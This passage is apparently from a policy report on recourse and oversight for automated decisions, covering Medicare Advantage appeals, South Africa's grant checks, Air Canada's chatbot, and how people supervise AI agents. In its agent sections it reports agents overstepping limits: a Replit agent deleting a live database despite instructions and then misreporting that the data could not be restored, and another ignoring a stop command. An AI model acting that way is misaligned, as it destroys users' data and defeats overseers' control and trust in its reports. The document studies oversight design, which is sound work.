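Recourse costs much less than having a person review every case beforehand, because staff look only at disputed decisions. Whether it can replace that review depends on how many of the wrong decisions people dispute. Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run plans under the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has unusually good data on this. The insurers require *prior authorization* for many treatments, meaning the patient's doctor or hospital must get approval in advance.

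Medicare Advantage insurers refused all or part of 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. The inspector general of the US health department separately examined June 2024 requests for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The shares in the table come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last column is the product of those shares.

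| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Denials reversed, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Most patients who appealed a nursing-facility denial won, but 83 per cent of all such denials stood, nearly all because nobody appealed. Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports from the inspector general's findings that patients waited around six days for an answer to an appeal, and 17 per cent waited ten days or more. Many patients spend the wait in a hospital bed.

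Newer figures show how often appeals succeed, but not how often patients or doctors appeal. In 2025, the six largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of the non-urgent denials that patients or doctors appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The success rate may not have fallen from 80.7 per cent, because the older figure covers all insurers and includes urgent requests.

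None of these figures separates denials by software from denials by staff, so they are evidence about recourse, not automation. The closest to such a comparison is the figure for naviHealth, a contractor that handled half of all the nursing-facility requests and, according to press reports, uses AI to assess patients' needs. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's appealed denials, compared with 95 per cent across all the companies in the review.

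### Why reversals don't reveal the error rate

Appeals are not a random sample of denials, so we can't conclude from them that about 80 per cent of all denials are wrong. A doctor is more likely to appeal when the patient's case is strong, which would make the denials that nobody appeals more accurate than the rest. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know how to, which would raise the share of unappealed denials that are wrong.

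A reversal doesn't always show that the original decision was wrong. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. Medicare Advantage insurers also have a reason to reverse denials, because any denial they uphold on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the insurer's public quality rating. Two other US insurance markets that KFF examined have no such automatic review, and insurers there reversed only 47 and 43 per cent of appealed denials.

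The 2024 appeals alone are not enough to estimate what share of denials were wrong. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was right, that share could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if all the denials that nobody appealed were right, to 98 per cent, if all of them were wrong.

Only a random sample of denials can narrow down how many were wrong. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, experts reviewed 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13 per cent of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Patients and doctors appealed 7.5 per cent of denials that year, and insurers reversed just over 80 per cent of the denials appealed, or about 6 per cent of all denials.

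These figures imply that between about 6 and 14 per cent of the denials that nobody appealed were wrong. That is far below 80 per cent, but it applies to millions of decisions. The figures also imply that appeals corrected at most 46 per cent of wrongful denials (6 of every 13), even if every reversal corrected a wrongful denial. The sample was small and didn't cover every insurer, so this upper limit could be quite inaccurate.

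A catch rate of 46 per cent would fall between the 20 per cent of the weak reviewers and the 60 per cent of the good ones in the example with 10,000 cases. But a reviewer catches a mistake before it does harm, while an appeal comes afterwards. Appeals also correct mistakes in only one direction, since nobody appeals an award that is too generous. Recourse is therefore a reasonable substitute for prior review where a wrong outcome does little harm and is easy to undo, such as a refused refund of ten euros, but a poor one where a week's delay does damage.

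### South Africa's R370 grant

In defending its Social Relief of Distress grant, the South African government relied on applicants' ability to contest decisions to make up for crude checks. The grant started in May 2020 as emergency pandemic support and now pays R370 (about US$23) a month to roughly 8 million adults with little or no income. Software compares applicants' details with government databases and, since 2022, has also checked their bank accounts every month. It applies an income limit of R624 a month, and the court papers don't describe any machine learning.

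The databases caused problems from the beginning. By the end of May 2020, the agency that pays the grant had rejected 2.1 million applications because the applicants appeared in unemployment insurance records. It later said that up to 85 per cent of those rejections may have been wrong, according to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*. The bank check shows how much money arrived but not why, so a loan, or cash held for a relative, can look like income.

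A rejected applicant could appeal online within 90 days, but the regulations barred her from submitting evidence that she hadn't provided when she applied. If a neighbour had paid R700 into her account so that she could buy him medicine, she would have had no reason to explain the deposit in advance, and she could no longer explain it once the check had counted it.

Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations, and a High Court judge ruled in their favour in January 2025 (Twala, 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*). He accepted that a government distributing public money needs safeguards against fraud and error, but held that these must be reasonable and fair and must not deliberately exclude people entitled to the grant. He also rejected the argument that the grant was only a temporary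 measure, and gave it the same legal status as other grants.

The National Treasury had argued that the bank check was the most reliable way to prove people's income, and that appeals would correct any mistakes. But the appeals didn't allow new evidence, so they couldn't correct mistakes about the facts. The government's lawyers conceded that the process was too narrow, and Twala wrote that it should allow new evidence and a "fresh determination on the merits".

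The ruling struck down the rules that authorised the automated bank and database checks, as Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains. It also ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the grant over time, and lift the income limit. The ruling doesn't outlaw automated checks in general. Mark Gaffley, the legal scholar who wrote the article, concludes that such systems are "not inherently unlawful" but need monitoring.

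It is harder to say how many people the checks wrongly excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when the bank check began. But the government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 that month and made everybody apply again, so the fall doesn't measure the software's mistakes. The campaigners cited an estimate that 35 per cent of eligible applicants were wrongly rejected, which researchers had inferred from old unemployment data and the rate at which people change jobs.

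According to Roberts (2026), the campaigners also claim that 99 per cent of appeals fail. If that is right, it is the reverse of the Medicare figures and an equally poor measure of the error rate. If nobody may look at new evidence, appeals will fail whether the original decisions are right or wrong.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, judges of the Supreme Court of Appeal asked whether an online-only system unfairly excludes people without phones, internet access or digital skills, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The government warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. That estimate concerns who should get the grant and how much it should pay, so it is of little use in judging what it would cost to let people explain a bank deposit. The court reserved judgment, and the social development department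 says it can't finalise its policy on longer-term income support until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A customer may also need recourse against wrong advice. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the airline didn't accept claims after the journey, as a page the chatbot linked to stated. Moffatt claimed after travelling, and the airline refused. He had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which an employee eventually admitted was misleading, but the airline offered him only a C$200 voucher.

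Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, mostly online. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, and that he could have read the correct rule on the linked page. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had to take reasonable care to keep the website accurate, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

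The tribunal applied the ordinary law on negligent misstatements, so it didn't matter how the chatbot worked, and the airline offered no evidence about that. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally to a misstatement in a leaflet. That makes it hard for a provider to argue that software is responsible for its own answers.

Moffatt reached a person who agreed with him but did not correct the mistake, and it took him 15 months to get a tribunal to do so. Few people would go that far for the price of a flight. If one in a hundred misled customers did, the airline's expected cost would be about C$8 per wrong answer, which gives it little reason to improve the chatbot.

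### Rights to speak to a person

Data protection law provides for human intervention in significant decisions that software makes alone. It doesn't help somebody who only wants to ask a person about a missing parcel. No general right to speak to a person exists across the EU, but several newer rules cover parts of customer service:

- The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services such as marketplaces and social networks to offer users a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. Larger platforms must also have qualified staff supervise their decisions on complaints about removed content or suspended accounts. These duties have applied in full since February 2024.
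- An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, adopted in 2023, lets a consumer who is dealing with a chatbot ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026.
- Spain's customer service law of December 2025 covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. Customers can ask for a person, and companies must normally answer 95 per cent of calls within three minutes. Existing companies have until late December 2026 to adapt.

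The United States has no general federal right of this kind. A 2025 Senate bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would let callers ask for a transfer to a human agent in the United States.

These rules mostly cover access to a person, which is only the fourth of the claimant's six steps. A company could answer every call in two minutes with staff who have only the information the chatbot has and cannot issue a refund. The rule on platform complaints also covers the decision itself. Companies sometimes return to human contact without a legal duty to do so, as the payments firm Klarna did in 2025.

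### Waiting times and who complains

Making decisions easier to contest creates more work for staff. The benefit office handles ten appeals a week at two hours each, which leaves ten hours of officers' time for phone calls and mismatched records. If clearer letters doubled the number of appeals to 20, the office could handle only 15, even if officers spent those ten hours on appeals too. The other five would join a queue each week, and after 12 weeks 60 people would be waiting, which is four weeks' work. Somebody with a strong case could then wait longer than they would have under the old letters.

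A separate route for correcting data prevents most of this. Suppose half of the 20 appeals are about a wrong wage record, and an officer can fix each one in ten minutes. The total then falls from 40 hours to 21 hours and 40 minutes, which is barely more than before the increase. This works only if the officer who corrects the record can also change the decision based on it.

The people with the most to lose may be the least able to complain. The Medicare Rights Center hears from patients who don't know how to begin an appeal and from others who can't wait for one. These callers may be better placed than most, because they have found a helpline. A South African refused a grant because of a database error needs internet access to appeal, which the people the grant is meant for often can't afford.

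There is little direct evidence on who appeals. The Medicare data contain no information on individual patients, but they show that whether a denial is appealed depends on more than whether it was wrong. In 2024, the share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6 per cent at the insurer Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may be less inclined to fight its decisions. Doctors and hospitals often appeal on a patient's behalf, so a patient with a persistent doctor has an advantage over an equally ill patient without one.

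If recourse mainly helps confident people, a provider that learns only from complaints will fix the problems those people have. The benefit office can limit this by looking for other claims with the same fault after each successful appeal and correcting them, even if nobody has complained.

The office can also check refusals that nobody has appealed. If an officer decided five of them afresh each week, without seeing the first result, the office would have 60 checked cases after 12 weeks. If 6 of those refusals were wrong, it could estimate that about 10 per cent of all such refusals are wrong, give or take 8 percentage points. These checks would take three hours and twenty minutes a week. Together with the planted errors that test its reviewers, they would leave its four officers only an hour and twenty minutes for phone calls, so the office would need more staff or fewer tests.

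## Supervising AI agents that act many times without asking

Refusing a benefit claim is a single decision that an officer can read before it takes effect and the claimant can contest afterwards. An AI agent, by contrast, may take hundreds of actions during one job, and most of them, such as opening a file or searching a database, are too small for anybody to contest.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle 400 refund requests a day. The agent takes about 12 actions per request, such as reading the customer's message, finding the order, checking the delivery record and applying the returns policy. At ten seconds each, staff would need 13 hours and 20 minutes to approve the day's 4,800 or so actions. In the same time, they could spend two minutes reviewing each completed request. That would probably catch more mistakes, because staff can't tell from a prompt to open an order record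 that the refund will be wrong. If staff approve nothing, they see only the result, after the money has been paid out.

Users who must approve every action also soon start approving automatically, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Because the paper examined only cases where agents mishandled files, it can't show how often auto-approval goes wrong.

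### Limits on tools and limits on independence

Between approving everything and approving nothing, a provider can choose several settings:

- which tools and data the agent may use;
- which actions need a person's approval;
- how much it may spend, or how many actions it may take, in a given time;
- whether its actions take effect at once or first go into a draft that staff can cancel;
- when it must pause and ask;
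- how a user can interrupt it.

Safin and Balta divide such measures into those that change how independently an agent works and those that change what it can do. A *checkpoint*, where the agent always stops for a person, reduces its independence. So does *escalation*, where the agent stops only if it judges that it can't safely continue. Handing part of the job to a second agent increases independence and makes it harder to trace a mistake to its source.

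The other measures don't change how independently the agent acts. The provider can add or remove tools, or *fence* a tool by building limits into it. For example, a fenced payment tool can reject a €500 refund, so the limit doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. With *write staging*, the agent only creates a draft, and the official record changes when somebody commits it.

A shop that worries about wrong refunds can require staff to approve every refund without limiting the amount, or it can cap refunds at €50 without requiring approval. Approval takes staff time and works only if staff check carefully. The cap needs neither, but a customer who is owed €80 has to wait for a person.

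In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a provider makes an agent more independent without changing its tools. A public body uses the agent to sort incoming mail, summarise it and email it to the responsible unit. The agent can read case records but can't change anything outside this task. The designers considered having an expert approve every email. As the sorting became more accurate, they left this checkpoint out and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. Safin and Balta give no error rates, so the example explains the method but doesn't show that leaving out the checkpoint was safe.

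They also treat these emails as reversible, because a unit that receives the wrong letter can forward it. That is reasonable for a parking complaint, but if the letter contains a medical diagnosis, forwarding it doesn't undo the disclosure to the wrong unit.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the service. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it still had the access to delete the data. It also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Mitchell and colleagues cite the case as an example of an agent silently editing or deleting files.

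Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company announced that it would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. Separate databases and the planning mode limit what the agent can do, and the backups make its mistakes easier to undo. None of these measures relies on the agent obeying an instruction, which it had failed to do.

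Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. A stop command is of little use if it is only a message that the agent may ignore, so the stop button has to cut off the agent's access to its tools.

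Agents can also do damage without breaking an explicit instruction. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic, lists incidents from the company's internal log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and the agent deleted branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the local copies. The agent had permission to delete them, and the deletion was related to the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, concludes that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. In 2026 several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed incidents in which their agents went beyond their authorised scope.

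### Settings for a refund agent

Suppose that of the shop's 400 daily requests, the agent would grant 280 refunds of up to €50 and 40 larger ones, and refuse 80. The shop could choose these settings:

| Setting | What the shop chooses | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and data | The agent sees only the customer's own orders and can pay only to the card used for the purchase | A customer's message that tricks the agent into paying somebody else |
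| Approval | Staff decide all refusals and any refund that takes an order's total above €50 | Expensive mistakes, wrongful refusals, and large refunds split into small ones |
| Spending limit | Automatic refunds stop at €1,000 an hour until a person has looked | A fault that repeats itself |
| Reversible execution | Each refund waits two hours before the money leaves | Mistakes that staff notice quickly |
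| Pauses by the agent | It asks if it can't find the order or if two rules conflict | Guesswork |
| Interruption | Staff can stop one request or all of them | Faults that no rule foresaw |

Staff decide 120 requests a day, which takes eight hours at four minutes each. This is five hours and 20 minutes less than approving every small action, and staff see a whole request each time.

If the average automatic refund is €20, the agent pays out €5,600 a day, or about €233 an hour, so the hourly limit leaves room for busy periods. If a fault makes the agent refund €50 to everybody, the limit stops it after 20 refunds, and staff who look within two hours can cancel all of them. But if the agent gets only 5 per cent of its refunds wrong, it makes 14 mistakes a day, worth €280, and stays well below the limit. The shop can find those mistakes only by checking a sample of refunds.

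Spending limits protect the shop rather than the customer. An agent that wrongly refuses every customer spends nothing and never reaches the limit, so a person needs to review refusals even when the sums are small.

Stopping an agent also takes some preparation. If staff stop it after it issues a refund but before it records the refund, the agent may pay again when it restarts. The payment tool should therefore reject a second payment for the same request.

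### How people supervise a coding agent

Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which sells one. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Some came from Claude Code, a coding agent that at the time asked users to approve each action by default but let them turn on full auto-approval.

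People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of them, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run, watching it, and stepping in when something goes wrong.

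The agent also limited its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic concedes that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

The study also covered 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of these actions. About 8,000 of them (0.8 per cent) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even at that low rate, an agent that takes 300 actions would take two or three that nobody can undo. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67 per cent) than on the simplest ones (87 per cent).

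The data come from one company's models, and one of them, Claude, did the classifying. Researchers who checked its work found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73 per cent is an upper limit. Claude also couldn't reliably tell real use from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test the result before releasing it, which a shop can't do with a refund.

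### Active monitoring or approval fatigue?

If Mitchell and colleagues are right about approval fatigue, people who switch on auto-approval may simply have given up reviewing the prompts, and the rise from 20 to 40 per cent is a warning sign.

A higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean better supervision. A new user who dislikes an action can reject it at the prompt, but a user with auto-approval can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise with auto-approval even if both groups objected equally often. Many interruptions also aren't made to catch a mistake. In Anthropic's analysis, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had already received enough help. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3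 over five months, which the company also presents as good news. If more interruptions and fewer interventions can both be good signs, neither figure is a good measure of the quality of supervision.

Six months later, the company published figures that support the critics, at least on approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Nearly all of those actions may have been harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

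The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for a new product setting. Still, these factors would need to have large effects to explain a catch rate as low as 13.6 per cent.

Users seem to pay more attention when they have something meaningful to judge. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of them had probably changed their minds rather than caught a mistake, but the rejections suggest that a provider should ask users to approve plans and outcomes more often than single steps.

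Independent evidence partly supports both sides. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Fifty-seven per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which fits Anthropic's account. But 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. The share was 61 per cent even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

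Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who gave agents more independence compensated with closer review or more safeguards, and found none. These developers tended to scrutinise approvals less. Only 20 per cent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Warning developers about risks may not make them much more careful, since those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 per cent, against 43 per cent of the others). These are self-reports from volunteers, and heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

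Approval fatigue and active monitoring can both occur. Someone who notices she no longer reads the prompts might sensibly switch them off and watch the agent's work instead. But none of these studies tested whether watching works. Anthropic's testers approved actions one at a time, so the experiment provides little evidence about experienced users who let the agent act without asking.

A provider could collect data that would distinguish the two explanations:

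| What to measure | If users monitor actively | If users are fatigued |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless imitations of dangerous actions, planted while the agent runs on auto-approval | Experienced users stop most of them | Most go through |
| When interruptions come | Before a mistake takes effect | Afterwards, or because the agent is slow |
| Time spent reviewing | Longer for complex or risky actions | The same few seconds for everything |
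| Requests for more information | More when the stakes are higher | Few, whatever the stakes |
| The same users over several months | Fewer harmful actions get through | As many or more get through |

The planted actions would be the most informative, like the planted errors in the benefit office. Following the same users over time also matters, because Anthropic compared different people with different amounts of experience. Those who reach 750 sessions may already have differed at the start from those who gave up after ten.

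### Standing rules and automated approval

Letting users set rules in advance is one way to reduce prompts. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

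The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they also gave the weakest protection. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with case-by-case approval and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. Users had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, users had personally approved 133.

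By these figures, people asked to approve every action stopped about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment. It was probably easier for them to stay vigilant because they saw only 18 prompts and should have refused more than a third of those.

The other option is to have software approve the agent's actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. A separate model checks the riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system goes back to asking the user.

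In the experiment with the dangerous command, the automated check blocked 937 of 1,053 attempts, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only six of the 116 that it let through, so adding their review to the check would have made almost no difference. The check did less well in an earlier test on 52 unauthorised actions from real sessions, where it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

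Automated approval reduces interruptions. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and that only about 7 per cent of chats that use it are interrupted. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions the reviewer lets through.

Anthropic also argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but its experiment supports it. The refund shop could reasonably let software check the thousands of small lookups. It should be more careful with refusals, because checking whether an agent may refuse a refund doesn't establish whether the customer is owed one.

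### Agents and old systems in German public bodies

A public office has to fit any of these settings into its existing systems and routines. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The officials described how their agencies supervise digital projects in general, so the conclusions about AI agents are mostly the researchers' own.

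In these agencies, separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity approve a project at set points, for instance when it starts, uses a new kind of data or moves to a new stage. Oversight largely stops after approval. This can work for a fixed-rule calculator, but an agent may act differently on each case, so somebody has to keep watching it. Schmitz and colleagues think the departments that use the agent must do most of this work. But the officials said staff outside the digital units often have few digital skills and a heavy workload, and see supervising imperfect tools as an extra burden. Officials who had worked in mixed teams of technical, legal and operational staff reported better results.

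The researchers also warn that many public services still rely on a patchwork of old systems and manual steps. They advise designers not to assume that software can observe the whole process, and to let people take over where automated oversight falls short. In a benefit office, for example, a claimant might send payslips on paper and an officer might type the figures into an old database. If the officer misread a payslip, the agent's log would show the income figure it used but not the mistake.

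Old systems can also rule out the safest settings. Write staging needs a system that can hold a draft before making it final. If the office's payment system can't do this, Safin and Balta suggest putting a separate queue in front of it, from which a person releases each payment. This would let the office cancel a wrong payment before it goes out, but would also delay correct ones. Even at one minute each, releasing the invented benefit office's 240 new payments would take an officer four hours a week.

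## Raising, lowering and withdrawing automation after launch

A provider chooses its first level of automation based on a forecast of how well the software will perform. Once the service is running, the provider may find that it can automate more, or that it has to hand work back to staff. Either change is easier if the provider has prepared for it. The Australian health department reportedly launched its aged care algorithm without a live trial, so it first saw the algorithm's real results on people already waiting for care.

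### Four stages and a way back

Suppose the invented benefit office had eight officers before it bought its software, just enough to decide all 300 weekly claims by hand. It wants the software to make the 180 awards to people with steady wages, which would leave enough work for four officers. It can get there in four stages:

| Stage | Who makes the 180 weekly awards | Condition for moving on | Officers |
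|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Officers make all of them; the software answers the same claims, but nobody acts on its answers | No wrong award among 299 checked | 8 |
| Small share | Software makes 18, chosen at random | Claimants query the software's awards no more often than the officers' | 8 |
| Wider scope | Software makes 90 | No wrong award among another 299, and no group with clearly more mistakes | 8, two of them checking the software |
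| Full scope | Software makes all 180 | None, but audits continue | 4 |

Silent running, when the software assesses claims but officers still decide them, is the only stage in which the software's mistakes harm nobody. Managers may want to skip it because it costs money and saves none. When an officer and the software disagree, a senior officer works out who was right. She should also recheck the claims on which they agree, because both may have made the same mistake, such as counting a stranger's wages as the claimant's.

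The office can't learn from silent running whether claimants understand the software's letters, so it next lets the software make a few real awards. The office should pick the claims for this at random, because officers would probably choose the simplest ones and make the software look better than it is.

Before each stage begins, the office should write down the conditions for advancing to the next. Otherwise a manager who has already promised the savings will have to decide whether an error rate of 1.5 per cent is good enough. The office also needs written conditions for going back a stage, such as two wrong awards in one month's audit, and a named person who can order it.

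### How many awards to audit

If 1 per cent of the software's awards are wrong, the chance of finding no mistake among *n* awards picked at random is 0.99 to the power *n*. That chance falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. An office that checks 299 random awards and finds none wrong can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. When an audit finds no mistakes, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of awards checked.

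The office needs a larger sample if it wants to allow for some mistakes:

| Wrong awards found | Awards to check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

It has to choose a row in advance. If it planned to check 299 awards, but extended the check to 473 whenever it found one mistake and passed the software if it found no more, software with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

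Good software is also likely to fail the test with the smallest sample. If the true error rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted maximum, the software has only a 22 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 299 awards. With 773 awards and three permitted mistakes, its chance of passing rises to about 46 per cent.

Auditing takes staff time, which is a reason not to cut the number of officers early. At 40 minutes each, 299 checks take about 200 hours. In the third stage, the two officers the software has freed can check all 90 awards it makes each week and finish the audit in under four weeks. Once only four officers are left, with ten spare hours a week between them, the same audit takes 20 weeks, and a faulty update could go unnoticed for most of that time.

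Small groups take even longer to assess. If people with weekly pay receive 9 of the 180 awards, the office would have to check all the group's awards for 33 weeks to show that the error rate for those awards is below 1 per cent.

### Figures that improve while the service gets worse

Most providers also watch figures that cost less to collect than an audit. Each can improve for a bad reason:

| Measure | Good reason for an improvement | Bad reason | How to tell |
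|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in random audits fall | The software is better | Auditors see its answer first and agree with it | Hide the answer from auditors |
| Overrides fall | The software is better | Reviewers have stopped reading the files | Plant errors |
| Referrals fall | The software can handle more cases | It has become more confident but no more accurate, or somebody moved the threshold | Audit cases it did not refer |
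| Repeat contacts fall | People got an answer the first time | They gave up, or phoned instead of using the chat | Follow customers across all channels |
| Complaints fall | Fewer things go wrong | The complaint form is harder to find | Ring a random sample of customers |
| Reversals on appeal fall | First decisions are better | Appeal staff no longer look at new evidence | Have somebody else decide a sample afresh |
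| Differences between groups shrink | The worse-served group is doing better | The better-served group is doing worse | Look at each group's own error rate |

An increase can mislead too, since clearer refusal letters may also bring in more complaints.

A random audit is the most reliable of these measures because it doesn't depend on a customer or reviewer noticing a mistake. But it is slow, so the office could use the other figures to decide where to look first. If overrides halve within a month of a software update, the office can plant errors that week instead of waiting for the next audit.

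Raw counts mislead whenever a service grows. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's driverless taxis tripled in Los Angeles in a year as the company put more cars on the road. But the crash rate per million miles was falling.

### California's permits for driverless taxis

California has authorized driverless taxis in stages, through two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or run cars without a driver. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers. CPUC (2022) describes four passenger permits. Two are for pilot programs, one with a safety driver in the car and one without, and the company can't charge fares under either. The other two are for commercial service, again with and without a safety driver.

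Permits can also limit where, when and how fast the cars drive. In February 2022, Cruise, owned by General Motors, could carry paying passengers on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo could drive at any hour and at up to 65 miles per hour. Both companies needed a safety driver in the car and had to stay off the road in heavy fog or rain. Regulators can relax such limits one at a time, much as the benefit office can automate awards without automating refusals.

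In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged her 20 feet (The Verge, *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*) while trying to pull over. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise the same month. According to the California State Assembly, the company lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

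Cruise had passed every permit stage two months before the crash, so the permits did not guarantee safety in an unusual sequence of events. They also depended on what the company told its regulators. Cruise later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to a federal agency, making the report false.

California tightened its rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. A company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 miles without one before it can apply to offer commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. A company needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level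 of automation or the days of operation, according to *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

The mileage requirement alone is weak evidence of safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. Even 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that a car's rate is below about 60 per million miles, which is 16 times the human rate. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

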